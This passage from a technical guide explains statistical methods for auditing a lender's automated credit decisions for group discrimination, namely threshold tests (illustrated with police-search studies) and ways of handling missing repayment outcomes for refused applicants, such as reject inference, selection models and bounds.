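| 2 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 102 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 800 | 400 | 206 | 194 |

An audit that compares only two groups, such as women and men or employees and the self-employed, always has two fewer observed rates than parameters to estimate. Collecting more units doesn't change this, because each one adds four observed rates but also two thresholds and two risk parameters.

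The priors have to supply the rest. A prior is a probability distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. The threshold test uses hierarchical priors, which treat a group's thresholds in different units as draws from a common bell curve on the log-odds scale. The model also estimates the curve's centre and width. If women's thresholds in the large regions all appear to be near 85%, the model will pull its estimate of women's threshold in a small region towards 85% unless that region's records provide strong evidence against it.

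If each group's threshold were exactly the same in every unit, an audit of women and men would have only two thresholds to estimate, and three units would supply 12 rates for 10 unknowns. The hierarchical prior is a compromise between assuming this and letting every threshold vary freely. It may suit an automated lender with one written cut-off better than it suits a hundred police departments, although the lender's effective thresholds can still differ between regions if its score is more accurate in some than in others.

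Simoiu and colleagues chose what they call weakly informative priors. Within two standard deviations, a group's average risk can range from 2% to 98%, and one unit's concentration can be some 50 times another's. They report that broader priors did not change their main results, but their data had four groups. An audit with two groups depends more on the priors and needs its own check. These priors are also less suited to a lender whose borrowers nearly all repay, because a repayment probability of 98% or 99% is at the edge of the two-standard-deviation range.

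Researchers have become more cautious in describing how the test's parameters are identified. Simoiu and colleagues wrote that the additive structure lets the data identify them. Jung and colleagues later wrote that the priors and structural form partly identify the test, and Gaebler and Goel call it sensitive to the exact form of the model. Sharad Goel co-wrote all three papers. For an audit with two groups, the parameter count supports the more cautious description.

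An auditor can also form more groups by crossing two characteristics. Sex and employment status (employee or self-employed), for example, give four groups, for which four units are enough. But the additive pattern must then hold for all four groups, and some of them may have few defaults.

### What can serve as a unit at one lender

Police departments are convenient units because there are many of them and they vary widely. A single automated lender has to find units like these within its own business.

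Regions are the closest equivalent to departments. The lender probably uses the same software in all of them, while incomes and default rates vary. But the makeup of each group may also vary by region. If self-employed applicants are mostly farmers in one region and consultants in another, their odds of repaying won't differ from those of employees by the same factor in both.

Loan products are natural units because they differ more in risk and often have their own cut-offs. But applicants choose their product, so women and men may differ in one way among car-loan applicants and in another among credit-card applicants. There may also be too few products, or they may be too different for one model. In North Carolina, Simoiu and colleagues left out the state highway patrol because it made 47% of the stops but only 12% of the searches. Similarly, it might make sense to leave a lender's mortgages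 out of an audit of its personal loans.

Months are easy to define but may add little. If the same kinds of people apply in March and April and the lender treats them alike, the second month mostly repeats the information in the first. Months help if something changed between them, and the auditor can build that change into the model. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, did this for Colorado and Washington, which legalised recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. They estimated thresholds before and after, and allowed each racial group's risks and threshold to shift at that date:

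$$t_{gd,\text{after}} = t_{gd,\text{before}} + \Delta_g,$$

with similar shifts for the mean and the concentration. Minority drivers faced the harsher search standard in both periods.

A lender's switch to a new scoring model on a known date can help in a similar way. Observing a second period doubles the number of rates but adds only three parameters per group. With two groups and three regions, there are then 24 rates and 20 unknowns, so the unknowns no longer outnumber the rates. The auditor must assume, however, that the switch moved a group's threshold by the same amount in every region.

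Yuan and Ye compare New York police stops made before and after dark during the same evening hours. They add the constraint that each group's risk distribution must be the same in daylight and darkness. Only the thresholds may change, and they may only fall after dark. When Yuan and Ye fitted the ordinary threshold test separately to daylight and dark stops, the estimated risk distributions differed sharply, even though sunset should hardly change who is carrying contraband.

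Even with two groups and no regions, a lender would have only 10 unknowns for 12 rates if it assumed that each group's risk distribution stayed the same across three periods. That assumption is reasonable if the lender moved its cut-off and kept the same model. It is much less reasonable if the lender introduced a new model, because $p$ depends on the information the lender uses. A better model puts more of the same applicants near 0 and 1, which changes the distribution.

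Adding structure to the threshold test can make its threshold estimates less accurate. Yuan and Ye simulated data for two groups in 50 precincts with known thresholds. Their constrained model found more of the truly biased precincts and flagged no unbiased ones. The ordinary test missed more of the biased precincts, but its threshold estimates were closer to the truth on average. Yuan and Ye attribute this to overfitting. The constrained model's lower accuracy should still concern an auditor who wants to know the size of a gap.

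### Fitting the model: searches in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues introduced the test with data on 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014. They fitted the model in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models. Stan moves from one set of parameter values to another, visiting each in proportion to its probability given the priors and the data. The sets it visits are called draws from the posterior distribution, and each sequence of draws is called a chain. The team ran five chains in parallel, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each as a warm-up, kept the next 2,500, and then checked that the chains had reached the same answer.

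In the traffic-stop study, each group's overall threshold is an average over departments, weighted by each department's total number of stops. Every group gets the same weights, so a difference in where people drive doesn't create a gap in the averages. A lending auditor can do the same with applications. The auditor can also compute the gap between two groups in every posterior draw, and the spread of those values shows how uncertain the gap is.

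For searches, the lower threshold is the harsher one:

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

A 95% credible interval contains the threshold with 95% probability if the model is right. Black and Hispanic drivers faced a lower search threshold than white drivers in nearly every department. The outcome test also suggests bias against Asian drivers, but the threshold test estimates a similar threshold for Asian and white drivers.

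The outcome test and the threshold test disagreed most sharply in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and found contraband in 16% of those searches. For white drivers, the figures were 2% and 13%. The outcome test indicated bias against white drivers, because searches of them succeeded less often. The threshold test indicated bias against black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them at a 6% chance of finding contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. In the fitted model, the share of drivers with more than a 20% chance of carrying contraband was four times as high among black drivers as among white drivers, and searches of these drivers raised the success rate for black drivers overall.

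Nobody knows the true thresholds in Raleigh, and Simoiu and colleagues admit it is hard to be sure which test is right. Their best evidence is a separate record of why officers searched. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely to end in a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband, and across the state such searches succeeded 52% of the time. This fits the model's explanation but doesn't confirm the estimates of 6% and 9%.

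Pierson and colleagues later found a similar conflict in a larger set of searches by state patrols. Searches of white and black drivers both found contraband 28% of the time, so the outcome test showed no bias against black drivers. But the estimated thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers, with intervals that did not overlap.

### Checking the fit

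A posterior predictive check compares the rates that the fitted model implies with the rates in the data. In North Carolina, the typical error was 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 points for the success rates of searches. The close match on search rates is weak evidence that the model fits well, because each group in each department has its own threshold, and the model can nearly always reproduce a search rate by moving that threshold. Success rates are a more demanding test, so in lending an auditor should look mainly at how well the model reproduces repayment.

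Even a good match on both rates can't confirm the thresholds, because very different thresholds can produce the same rates. Simoiu and colleagues therefore refitted the model in several ways to see whether the gaps would change.

The researchers split the traffic stops by year, time of day, and the driver's age and sex, and ran the test separately on each part. The thresholds varied, but those for black and Hispanic drivers were always lower than those for white drivers. They also ran placebo tests that replaced race with the day of the week or the season. The test found roughly equal thresholds for Mondays and Tuesdays, as a sound method should. A lending auditor could split the data by year or loan size, and use the weekday of the application as a placebo.

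Another check restricted the definition of a search. Officers need less evidence for some searches, such as when a driver is on probation, so a group with more of these searches would appear to face a lower threshold. When the team counted only searches that seemed to need probable cause, the threshold rose from 15% to 40% for white drivers and from 6% to 21% for Hispanic drivers, but only from 7% to 8% for black drivers. A stricter legal standard should raise thresholds somewhat. Both minority groups still had lower thresholds than white drivers, but the gaps widened considerably, and black drivers replaced Hispanic drivers as the group with the lowest threshold. The choice of which decisions to include can evidently change the estimates far more than the width of their credible intervals suggests.

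### A faster version

This refitting is slow because beta distributions take a long time to compute. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Emma Pierson, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel replace them with a family they call discriminant distributions.

In lending terms, a share $\phi$ of applicants would repay and the rest would default. The lender can't see which is which, but it receives a signal $x$ about each applicant. Among those who would default, the signal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among those who would repay, the mean is $\delta$ instead. The repayment probability of an applicant with signal $x$ is then

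$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\, e^{-\delta x + \delta^2/2}}.$$

The parameter $\delta$ measures how well the lender's information separates applicants who would repay from those who would default. If $\delta$ is 1, a random repayer has a 76% chance of having a higher signal than a random defaulter. The normal curves for repayers and defaulters must have the same standard deviation. Otherwise a higher signal would not always mean a higher repayment probability, so a cut-off on the signal would not be equivalent to a cut-off on repayment probability.

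Let $x_t$ be the signal at which $p$ equals the threshold, and $T(z)$ the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Then the two rates are

$$a = (1-\phi)\,T(x_t) + \phi\,T(x_t - \delta), \qquad q = \frac{\phi\,T(x_t - \delta)}{a}.$$

The second formula divides the number of approved repayers by the number of approved applicants. With $\phi = 0.8$, $\delta = 1$ and a threshold of 80%, $x_t$ is 0.5. The lender approves 69% of those who would repay and 31% of those who would default, so the approval rate is 61% and the repayment rate is 90%. The beta curve with the same mean and threshold gave 59% and 91%.

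Computers evaluate normal curves very quickly. On 2.7 million stops of pedestrians in New York, using normal curves instead of beta distributions cut the time to fit the model of frisks from 5,977 seconds to 42. The two versions' thresholds had a correlation of 0.95. The paper's nearly 100 runs of the test took less than a day in total and would have taken about two months with beta distributions. This speed makes it practical to try many priors and subsets of the data.

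The same work extends the test to decisions with no record of the people turned away. Police keep no record of the people they don't stop, so the team used census data to estimate the racial mix of the people officers encountered. An auditor who receives a lender's loans but not its refused applications would likewise need an outside estimate of who applied. In New York the results barely depended on the census estimate. When the team varied the white share of pedestrians from half to twice the census figure, the threshold for white pedestrians stayed between 5.7% and 6.1%, and the one for black pedestrians between 0.8% and 1.2%. This was partly because stops of white pedestrians found weapons much more often than stops of black pedestrians, a difference that doesn't depend on the census figure. The results might be less stable for a lender whose groups repay at similar rates.

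### What happens when an assumption fails

The model assumes one exact threshold for each group in each unit. In practice, staff may review some applications by hand, or the lender may change its cut-off halfway through the year. Researchers studying police searches have examined the effect of such inconsistency by simulating decisions with thresholds that vary randomly around a known value, then running the test on the results. In North Carolina, the estimates hardly changed even when the thresholds had a standard deviation of five percentage points. In New York, where researchers added noise on the log-odds scale, the estimated thresholds fell steadily as the noise grew, but the gap between white and minority pedestrians remained.

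A lender whose decisions are noisy approves some applicants below its threshold and rejects some above it, so fewer borrowers repay at the same approval rate. The model can then estimate a threshold that is too low. If the noise is similar for all groups, the estimates may still show the gap between their thresholds. But if a lender sends mainly self-employed applicants to manual review, noise in that review could lower the estimated threshold for them alone and hide a stricter standard. Gaebler and Goel's combined test has a related limit, as its guarantee extends to gradual cut-offs when the decision maker is similarly sensitive to risk in both groups.

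Systematic differences in the threshold within a unit are a more serious problem than noise. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment for secured loans and 90% for unsecured loans, and that 60% of men but only 30% of women apply for secured loans. The average threshold is then 84% for men and 87% for women, although the lender applies the same threshold to both within each product. An auditor who pools the products will find a gap of about three points, which disappears when each product is its own unit. Unrecorded differences in the threshold can therefore bias the test, even though unrecorded differences in risk do not. In lending, the most likely sources are loan size, collateral and interest rate, because a lender may accept a higher chance of default on a loan that costs it less or earns it more.

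The third step of the model also assumes that the lender judges risk correctly, since borrowers repay with the same probability $p$ that the lender compared with its threshold. If a score is too low for women but still ranks them correctly, a cut-off on the score is also a cut-off on their true repayment probability, and the test estimates this effective threshold rather than the written cut-off. If the ranking is also wrong, the errors act like noise in the threshold.

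The additive pattern is an assumption too. If women are better risks than men in most regions but not in one, the model's risk curves for that region will be wrong. The model will then shift the thresholds there to match the approval rates, so a difference in risk will appear as a difference in standards. Poor predictions of repayment in a few regions are a sign of this problem, and the auditor can refit the model without those regions.

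The shape of the distribution is the hardest assumption to check. A single-peaked curve would poorly describe a lender whose applicants form two clusters, such as people with long credit histories and people with almost none. The records show the share of applicants above the threshold and their average repayment, but not how many applicants are close to the threshold, so the model infers that number from the assumed curve. If the curve has too few applicants just above the threshold, the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on where the curve places them instead.

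An auditor can test the effect of the assumed shape by simulating a population with two clusters and equal thresholds, matching the lender's actual approval and repayment rates, and running the threshold test on it. If the test finds a gap as large as the one in the real data, the assumed shape alone could explain the finding. Fitting both the beta and the discriminant versions is a sensible precaution but less informative. The two families can take nearly the same shape, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result would hold for a population with two clusters.

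## How is repayment modelled when only approved loans are observed?

The threshold test needs no outcomes for refused applicants, but other methods, including risk-adjusted regression, depend on an estimate of whether those applicants would have repaid. As before, $D = 1$ means the lender approves an applicant, and $Y = 1$ means the applicant would repay. An auditor sees $D$ for everyone but $Y$ only where $D = 1$, a problem known as selective labels.

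Some audit quantities don't require repayment outcomes for rejected applicants. Approval rates don't involve $Y$, so the adverse impact ratio needs no correction. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) leaves approval rates out of its analysis for this reason. The repayment rate among approved borrowers can also be calculated directly from the records.

The true-positive rate, a common measure of fairness, does need the missing outcomes. It is the share of a group's good risks, the people who would repay, whom the lender approves. If the lender approves a share $a$ of the group, a share $q$ of those borrowers repay, and a share $m$ of the refused applicants would have repaid, then

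$$\Pr(D = 1 \mid Y = 1) = \frac{aq}{aq + (1-a)m}.$$

The records don't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 women and 540 of them repay. If half of the 400 refused women would have repaid, the true-positive rate is 540/740, or 73%. If 80% of them would have, it is 63%. Dropping the refused applicants doesn't solve the problem, because everyone left has a loan and the rate is therefore 100% for every group. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that the measured gap between groups is then always zero, however unequal the lender's decisions are.

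Calibration can be checked only above the cut-off, where an auditor can compare the lender's predictions with actual repayment, separately for women and men. The score could badly underrate women below the cut-off, at 0.70 for example, and the lender's records would not show it. The effective threshold lies on the border between approved and rejected applicants, so borrowers just above the cut-off provide evidence about it, but only from one side.

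### Extrapolating from approved borrowers

The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same inputs. This takes two conditions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, which in spite of the name allows approval to depend on the inputs $X$ in any way. It requires only that approval carries no further information about repayment:

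$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 0) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 1).$$

The second is overlap, which means that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval:

$$\Pr(D = 1 \mid X) > 0.$$

Without overlap, there are no approved borrowers with the same inputs to learn from.

According to Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, the first condition holds in lending if the lender decides only on recorded attributes, for instance by always following the same scorecard. It fails if staff overrule the score because of something outside the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. It can also fail if an earlier scorecard used a variable that the lender has since had to delete for privacy reasons.

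When an automated lender applies a fixed rule and the auditor has every input $X$, $X$ determines the decision. Once $X$ is known, the decision therefore adds no information about repayment, so outcomes are missing at random given $X$. But the fixed rule also violates overlap, because applicants who score below the cut-off have no chance of approval.

The auditor then has to extend a curve into a region without data, and the result depends on the choice of curve. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, approved borrowers score between 85 and 90, and repayment rises from 90% at 85 to 95% at 90. A straight line and a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve behind many scorecards, can both pass through these two points and differ by less than half a percentage point between them. At a score of 60, the line predicts that 65% of applicants would repay, and the logistic curve predicts 18%. More loans would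 help the auditor choose between the curves only if some went to people with lower scores.

An auditor who has only some of the lender's inputs faces the opposite problem. Overlap may hold, because the lender approves some applicants and refuses others who look identical in the auditor's data. But the first condition is doubtful, because the approved applicants probably looked better on the inputs the auditor can't see.

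Overlap can also hold in principle but be too weak to use. Instead of extending a curve, an analyst can weight each borrower by the inverse of their chance of approval, so that a borrower who had a 10% chance stands in for ten applicants. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examines this method using data from a German bank that received 9,780 consumer credit applications and accepted 4,000. The bank accepted 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. One borrower's estimated chance of acceptance was so small that they stood in for 307 applicants. With weights this uneven, the data carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted observations. Leaving out the new customers made the weights much more even but removed the 3,872 applicants the bank knew least about.

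Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, compared methods on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, all from people new to the bank. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The groups were applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions and everyone else.

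Since the real data lack outcomes for unfunded applications, the team simulated them. They used part of the data to estimate how the chances of funding and default depended on an applicant's information, then used these estimates to simulate funding decisions and defaults for every applicant. They trained models using only the simulated outcomes of funded loans and tested them against the simulated outcomes of all applicants. One approach, called "known good-bad" in the industry, ignores unfunded applicants. A second predicts their outcomes with a model fitted to the funded loans. A third uses such predictions for all applicants, including borrowers whose outcomes are known.

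When tested on all applicants, the two extrapolation methods ranked people by risk more accurately than any model that ignored unfunded applicants. Only one of the models that ignored them had a smaller gap in average predicted risk between the regions than the extrapolation methods did. When tested only on funded applicants, every method appeared to have a smaller gap between groups than it had among all applicants, and the models that ignored unfunded applicants looked more accurate than they were.

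However, the simulation made extrapolation easier because it met both conditions by design. The artificial defaults depended only on recorded information, and funding was partly random. A lender with a strict cut-off has no such randomness in its approvals, so extrapolation is harder for an auditor.

### Does reject inference help?

Filling in outcomes by extrapolation is one form of reject inference, and lenders also use several cruder ones. Hard cut-off augmentation labels each refused applicant a future repayer or defaulter, depending on whether their score is above or below a chosen cut-off. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among approved borrowers in the same band. Kozodoi and colleagues note that parcelling can work even when outcomes aren't missing at random, provided the analyst correctly guesses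 how much riskier the refused applicants are.

Practitioners have long disagreed about whether reject inference is worthwhile. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate gains. Most studies can't settle the disagreement because they test their methods on approved borrowers, for whom reject inference is unnecessary.

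Kozodoi and colleagues had better data, from a micro-lender that had approved some loans at random. Their own method, which labels only selected refused applicants, beat the alternatives when tested on these loans. They still concluded that reject inference is difficult and has only modest potential to improve a scorecard, and they saw more promise in correcting how lenders evaluate scorecards. Using a corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

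Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, studied lenders that repeatedly retrain their models on data completed by reject inference. According to Bücker, they found that accuracy can rise with this retraining while recall, the share of true cases that a model identifies, collapses. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which proposes another way to label refused applicants, also finds a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

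These studies mostly ask whether the lender's predictions get better. For an audit it matters more whether the errors are the same for each group. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in the filled-in outcomes distort a measured gap. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two groups in the share of all applicants who would repay, $r_g$ the share of group $g$ that the lender refuses, and $\epsilon_g$ the average amount by which the filled-in outcomes overstate repayment among those refused. The auditor then measures

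$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0.$$

Suppose the lender refuses 40% of women and 30% of men, and the repayment rates filled in for refused applicants are 10 percentage points too high for both groups. The error adds 4 points to the women's estimated repayment rate among all applicants and 3 to the men's, which shifts the gap by one point. If the error is 20 points for women and 10 for men, the gap shifts by 5 points.

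In practice, errors are likely to differ between groups. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, explain that a lender that refuses one group more often collects fewer outcomes for that group, and so knows less about its risk when training the next model. The group with the higher refusal rate therefore tends to have both more missing outcomes and less accurate estimates of them.

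### Two equations with correlated errors

Extrapolation ignores the possibility that approved applicants were better risks in ways the data don't record. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe this as a problem of omitted variables, in which something missing from the model links an applicant's acceptance to later repayment. The two-equation model allows for such a link. It has one equation for approval and one for repayment:

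$$D^* = \alpha_g + \gamma^{\top} X + \kappa Z + u, \qquad D = 1 \text{ if } D^* > 0,$$

$$Y^* = \beta_g + \beta^{\top} X + v, \qquad Y = 1 \text{ if } Y^* > 0.$$

Here $Y^*$ is the latent (unobserved) repayment variable, which is higher for applicants who are more likely to repay. The group terms $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ let women and men with the same inputs have different chances of approval and of repayment. The errors $u$ and $v$ stand for everything the auditor can't see. Each is standard normal, and their correlation is $\rho$. If $\rho$ is positive, applicants whom the lender favoured for unrecorded reasons also tend to repay more often.

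Write $a$ and $b$ for the parts of the two equations without the errors, $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi_2$ for its two-variable version. The probability of each kind of record is then

$$\Pr(\text{approved, repaid}) = \Phi_2(a, b; \rho),$$

$$\Pr(\text{approved, defaulted}) = \Phi(a) - \Phi_2(a, b; \rho),$$

$$\Pr(\text{refused}) = 1 - \Phi(a).$$

A computer searches for the parameters that make the lender's actual records most probable. The fitted model then gives the chance that a refused applicant would have repaid:

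$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 0) = \frac{\Phi(b) - \Phi_2(a, b; \rho)}{1 - \Phi(a)}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ strongly affects the predicted repayment rate among refused applicants. Suppose the lender approves half of the applicants with a given set of inputs, and 94% of those borrowers repay. If $\rho$ is 0, the model predicts that 94% of the refused applicants would have repaid, as extrapolation does. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it predicts 75%.

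To estimate $\rho$ credibly, the auditor needs the variable $Z$, which must change an applicant's chance of approval without affecting their chance of repaying. $Z$ therefore appears in the approval equation but not in the repayment equation, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. A lender's monthly budget for new loans might qualify. Suppose the lender approves 50% of these applicants in a month when the budget is small and 70% in a month when it is large, and the share of borrowers who repay falls from 94% to 91%. The extra borrowers then repay only about 84% of the time, roughly what a correlation of 0.5 implies. If $\rho$ were 0, repayment would have stayed at 94%. Without a $Z$, the estimate of $\rho$ depends entirely on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed, which the auditor cannot check for refused applicants.

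The model also yields a threshold. An applicant is exactly at the margin when $D^* = 0$, so that $u = -a$. Given this value of $u$, the chance of repayment is

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid D^* = 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{b - \rho a}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}\right).$$

Suppose women and men with the same inputs would both repay 84% of the time, but the lender approves 40% of the women and 50% of the men. With $\rho = 0.5$, the marginal woman has a 90% chance of repaying and the marginal man 88%. With $\rho = 0$, both have an 84% chance, because the lender's unrecorded reasons are then unrelated to risk. An auditor who gets $\rho$ wrong will therefore misestimate the gap between the thresholds.

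James Heckman published a two-stage version of the model for continuous outcomes in 1979. Kozodoi and colleagues credit Meng and Schmidt with the 1985 version for yes-or-no outcomes. In 1989 William Boyes, Dennis Hoffman and Stuart Low applied the model to credit scoring by estimating a lender's approvals and its borrowers' defaults together. In early trials on loan data, the model predicted repayment hardly better than a model of approved borrowers alone.

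The approach suits decisions made by loan officers better than those made by software. If a fixed rule makes every decision and the auditor has all its inputs, the approval equation has no error term, so there is no correlation to estimate. The model becomes useful again if staff review some cases, if the lender withholds some of the rule's inputs from the auditor, or if $D$ also depends on whether the applicant accepts the offer, since that choice may depend on things only the applicant knows.

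### Shadow variables

A shadow variable works the other way round from the excluded variable $Z$ above. It predicts repayment but plays no part in approval, once the auditor takes account of the other inputs and of whether the applicant would repay. With $W$ for the shadow variable, the second requirement is that

$$\Pr(D = 1 \mid Y, X, W) = \Pr(D = 1 \mid Y, X).$$

Unlike extrapolation, this approach lets approval depend on repayment itself, so it allows for the possibility that the lender picked out good risks using information missing from the data.

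The requirement implies that refused applicants who would repay have the same distribution of $W$ as approved borrowers who did repay, and likewise for defaulters. Suppose that, among applicants with the same inputs, 60% of the borrowers who repaid have had the same phone number for five years, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. If 44% of the refused applicants have had theirs that long, the share $m$ of refused applicants who would have repaid satisfies $0.60m + 0.20(1-m) = 0.44$, which gives $m = 0.6$.

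The method is unreliable if $W$ barely predicts repayment. An error of one percentage point in the figure for refused applicants shifts the estimate of $m$ by 2.5 points when the shares are 60% and 20%, but by 100 points when they are 41% and 40%.

Bücker shows how this problem undermined a published study of the German bank that he co-wrote. The bank had used 13 characteristics in its scorecard, and 169 of the 4,000 accepted applicants had defaulted. The original study, from 2013, used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it was the characteristic most weakly connected with acceptance. Bücker first reproduced the old results almost exactly, then found that this variable hardly predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a customary minimum of 10.

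The resulting estimate was nearly uninformative. It put the odds of acceptance for a good risk at 939 times those for a bad risk with the same recorded characteristics, but Bücker's reanalysis gave a 95% range from 1.6 to about 630,000 times. He doesn't guarantee that even this range has 95% coverage.

None of the other characteristics would have done better. Four of the 13 had no detectable direct effect on acceptance, but their test statistics for predicting repayment were all 3.0 or lower. Only the credit bureau score had a statistic above the minimum of 10, but it was one of the three strongest predictors of acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million applications from 2014 to Lending Club, an American online lender. All six characteristics he tested affected the funding decision. The credit score, which predicted repayment best, was about five times as important for funding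 as for repayment.

Bücker argues that this follows from how lenders build scorecards. A lender's scorecard affects approval only through the score. If a characteristic changes the score, it changes the chance of approval for applicants who are otherwise alike, so it can't be a shadow variable. A lender that builds its scorecard to predict default as well as possible will use any characteristic that improves the prediction, so the requirement rules out the characteristics that predict repayment.

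Bücker sees a few ways around this. A characteristic may affect repayment in a way the scorecard can't represent, such as when very low and very high values both signal risk but the scorecard allows only a straight-line effect. The lender may also have trained its score on a different population, or to predict default over a different period from the one the auditor cares about. In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic was usable only when the scorecard could capture none of its effect on repayment, so one that the lender merely underuses doesn't help.

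Sex may not be a valid shadow variable, even though many lenders must leave it out of the score. If the auditor lacks some of the lender's inputs and these differ between women and men, sex will predict approval through them. Using sex as a shadow variable would also assume that a woman and a man with the same recorded inputs and the same eventual outcome are equally likely to be approved, which is the kind of equality an audit is supposed to test.

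### Bounds without these assumptions

An auditor who accepts none of these assumptions can still calculate the best and worst cases. Either none of the refused applicants would have repaid or all of them would have, so the share of all applicants who would repay satisfies

$$aq \;\le\; \Pr(Y = 1) \;\le\; aq + (1 - a).$$

Suppose the lender approves 60% of women, of whom 90% repay, and 70% of men, of whom 88% repay. Among all women who applied, between 54% and 94% would repay, depending on whether none or all of the refused applicants would have repaid. For men the range is 62% to 92%. The men's range lies inside the women's, so the auditor can't say which group is the better risk. The widths of the ranges equal the refusal rates of 40% and 30%, and more data from the same lender won't narrow them. The threshold test gives a single value within each range because it assumes a particular curve.

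The true-positive rates are no clearer. Of the applicants who would repay, the lender approves between 57% and 100% of the women and between 67% and 100% of the men.

Observed repayment may also fail to show which of two scoring models is more accurate. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives an example in which only a quarter of the outcomes are known, and half of those are repayments. One model predicts default for everybody and the other predicts repayment for everybody, so they perform equally well on the known outcomes. The records would be the same whether the hidden outcomes were all defaults or all repayments. If they are all defaults, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all repayments, the figures are reversed.

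Limits on how much refused applicants can differ from approved ones narrow the range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from the difference in repayment between refused and approved applicants with the same inputs,

$$\delta(x) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 0, X = x) - \Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 1, X = x),$$

from which the repayment probability for everyone with those inputs follows:

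$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid X = x) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 1, X = x) + \Pr(D = 0 \mid X = x)\,\delta(x).$$

Setting $\delta$ to zero gives the same result as extrapolation, and leaving it unrestricted gives the best and worst cases. Between these extremes, the auditor chooses a range. One option is to assume that refused applicants default at some multiple of the rate for approved borrowers, and to set the lowest and highest plausible multiples. Other versions derive the range from outside evidence, such as repayment on the applicants' other loans.

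Leaving aside differences in inputs, such limits have these effects in the example:

| Assumed default rate of refused applicants | Women who would repay | Men who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 54–94% | 62–92% |
| 1 to 3 times the approved borrowers' rate | 82–90% | 81–88% |
| 1 to 1.2 times the approved borrowers' rate | 89–90% | 87–88% |
| The same as the approved borrowers' rate | 90% | 88% |

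The intervals separate only if the highest multiple is below 1.5. This is the breakdown level, beyond which the data no longer support the conclusion that women are better risks. The auditor can report this level and let others judge whether the refused applicants might have been more than 1.5 times as likely to default. In this example, most people would probably think they were, because lenders try to refuse the riskier applicants.

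Rambachan and colleagues applied the idea to the credit scores of personal loan applicants at the Commonwealth Bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences, the score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large these differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear.

Bücker puts a similar limit on the German bank's decisions, assuming that among existing customers with the same recorded characteristics, a good risk was at most 1.65 times as likely to get a loan as a bad one. Nine characteristics had a statistically significant connection with repayment among accepted borrowers. Under this limit, and after allowing for sampling error, the direction of the connection was certain only for the lowest credit bureau class. Self-employment had predicted worse repayment, but its effect was inconclusive even with a stricter limit of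 about 1.35. The effect of age was uncertain even if outcomes were missing at random, because the estimate now covered all existing customers who applied, not only those the bank had accepted. An audit of self-employed or older applicants that relies on a scorecard's estimated effects could go wrong in the same way.

These methods still need overlap, because they compare refused applicants with approved ones who have the same inputs. Below a strict cut-off, nobody is approved, so there is no one to compare them with. It can help there to make the weaker assumption that applicants with lower scores are no more likely to repay than those at the cut-off. If borrowers just above the cut-off repay 84% of the time among women and 80% among men, the upper limits in the example fall from 94% to 88% for women and from 92% to 86% for men. The lower limits stay at 54% and 62%, so it is still unclear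 which group is more likely to repay.

### Finding a fairer rule despite missing outcomes

The auditor may want to know whether the lender could have used a fairer rule that was at least as accurate. This is sometimes easier to establish than either rule's accuracy. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of rules that can't become fairer, or more accurate for one group, without getting worse in some other respect. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the gap in approval rates, a gap that doesn't depend on the missing outcomes.

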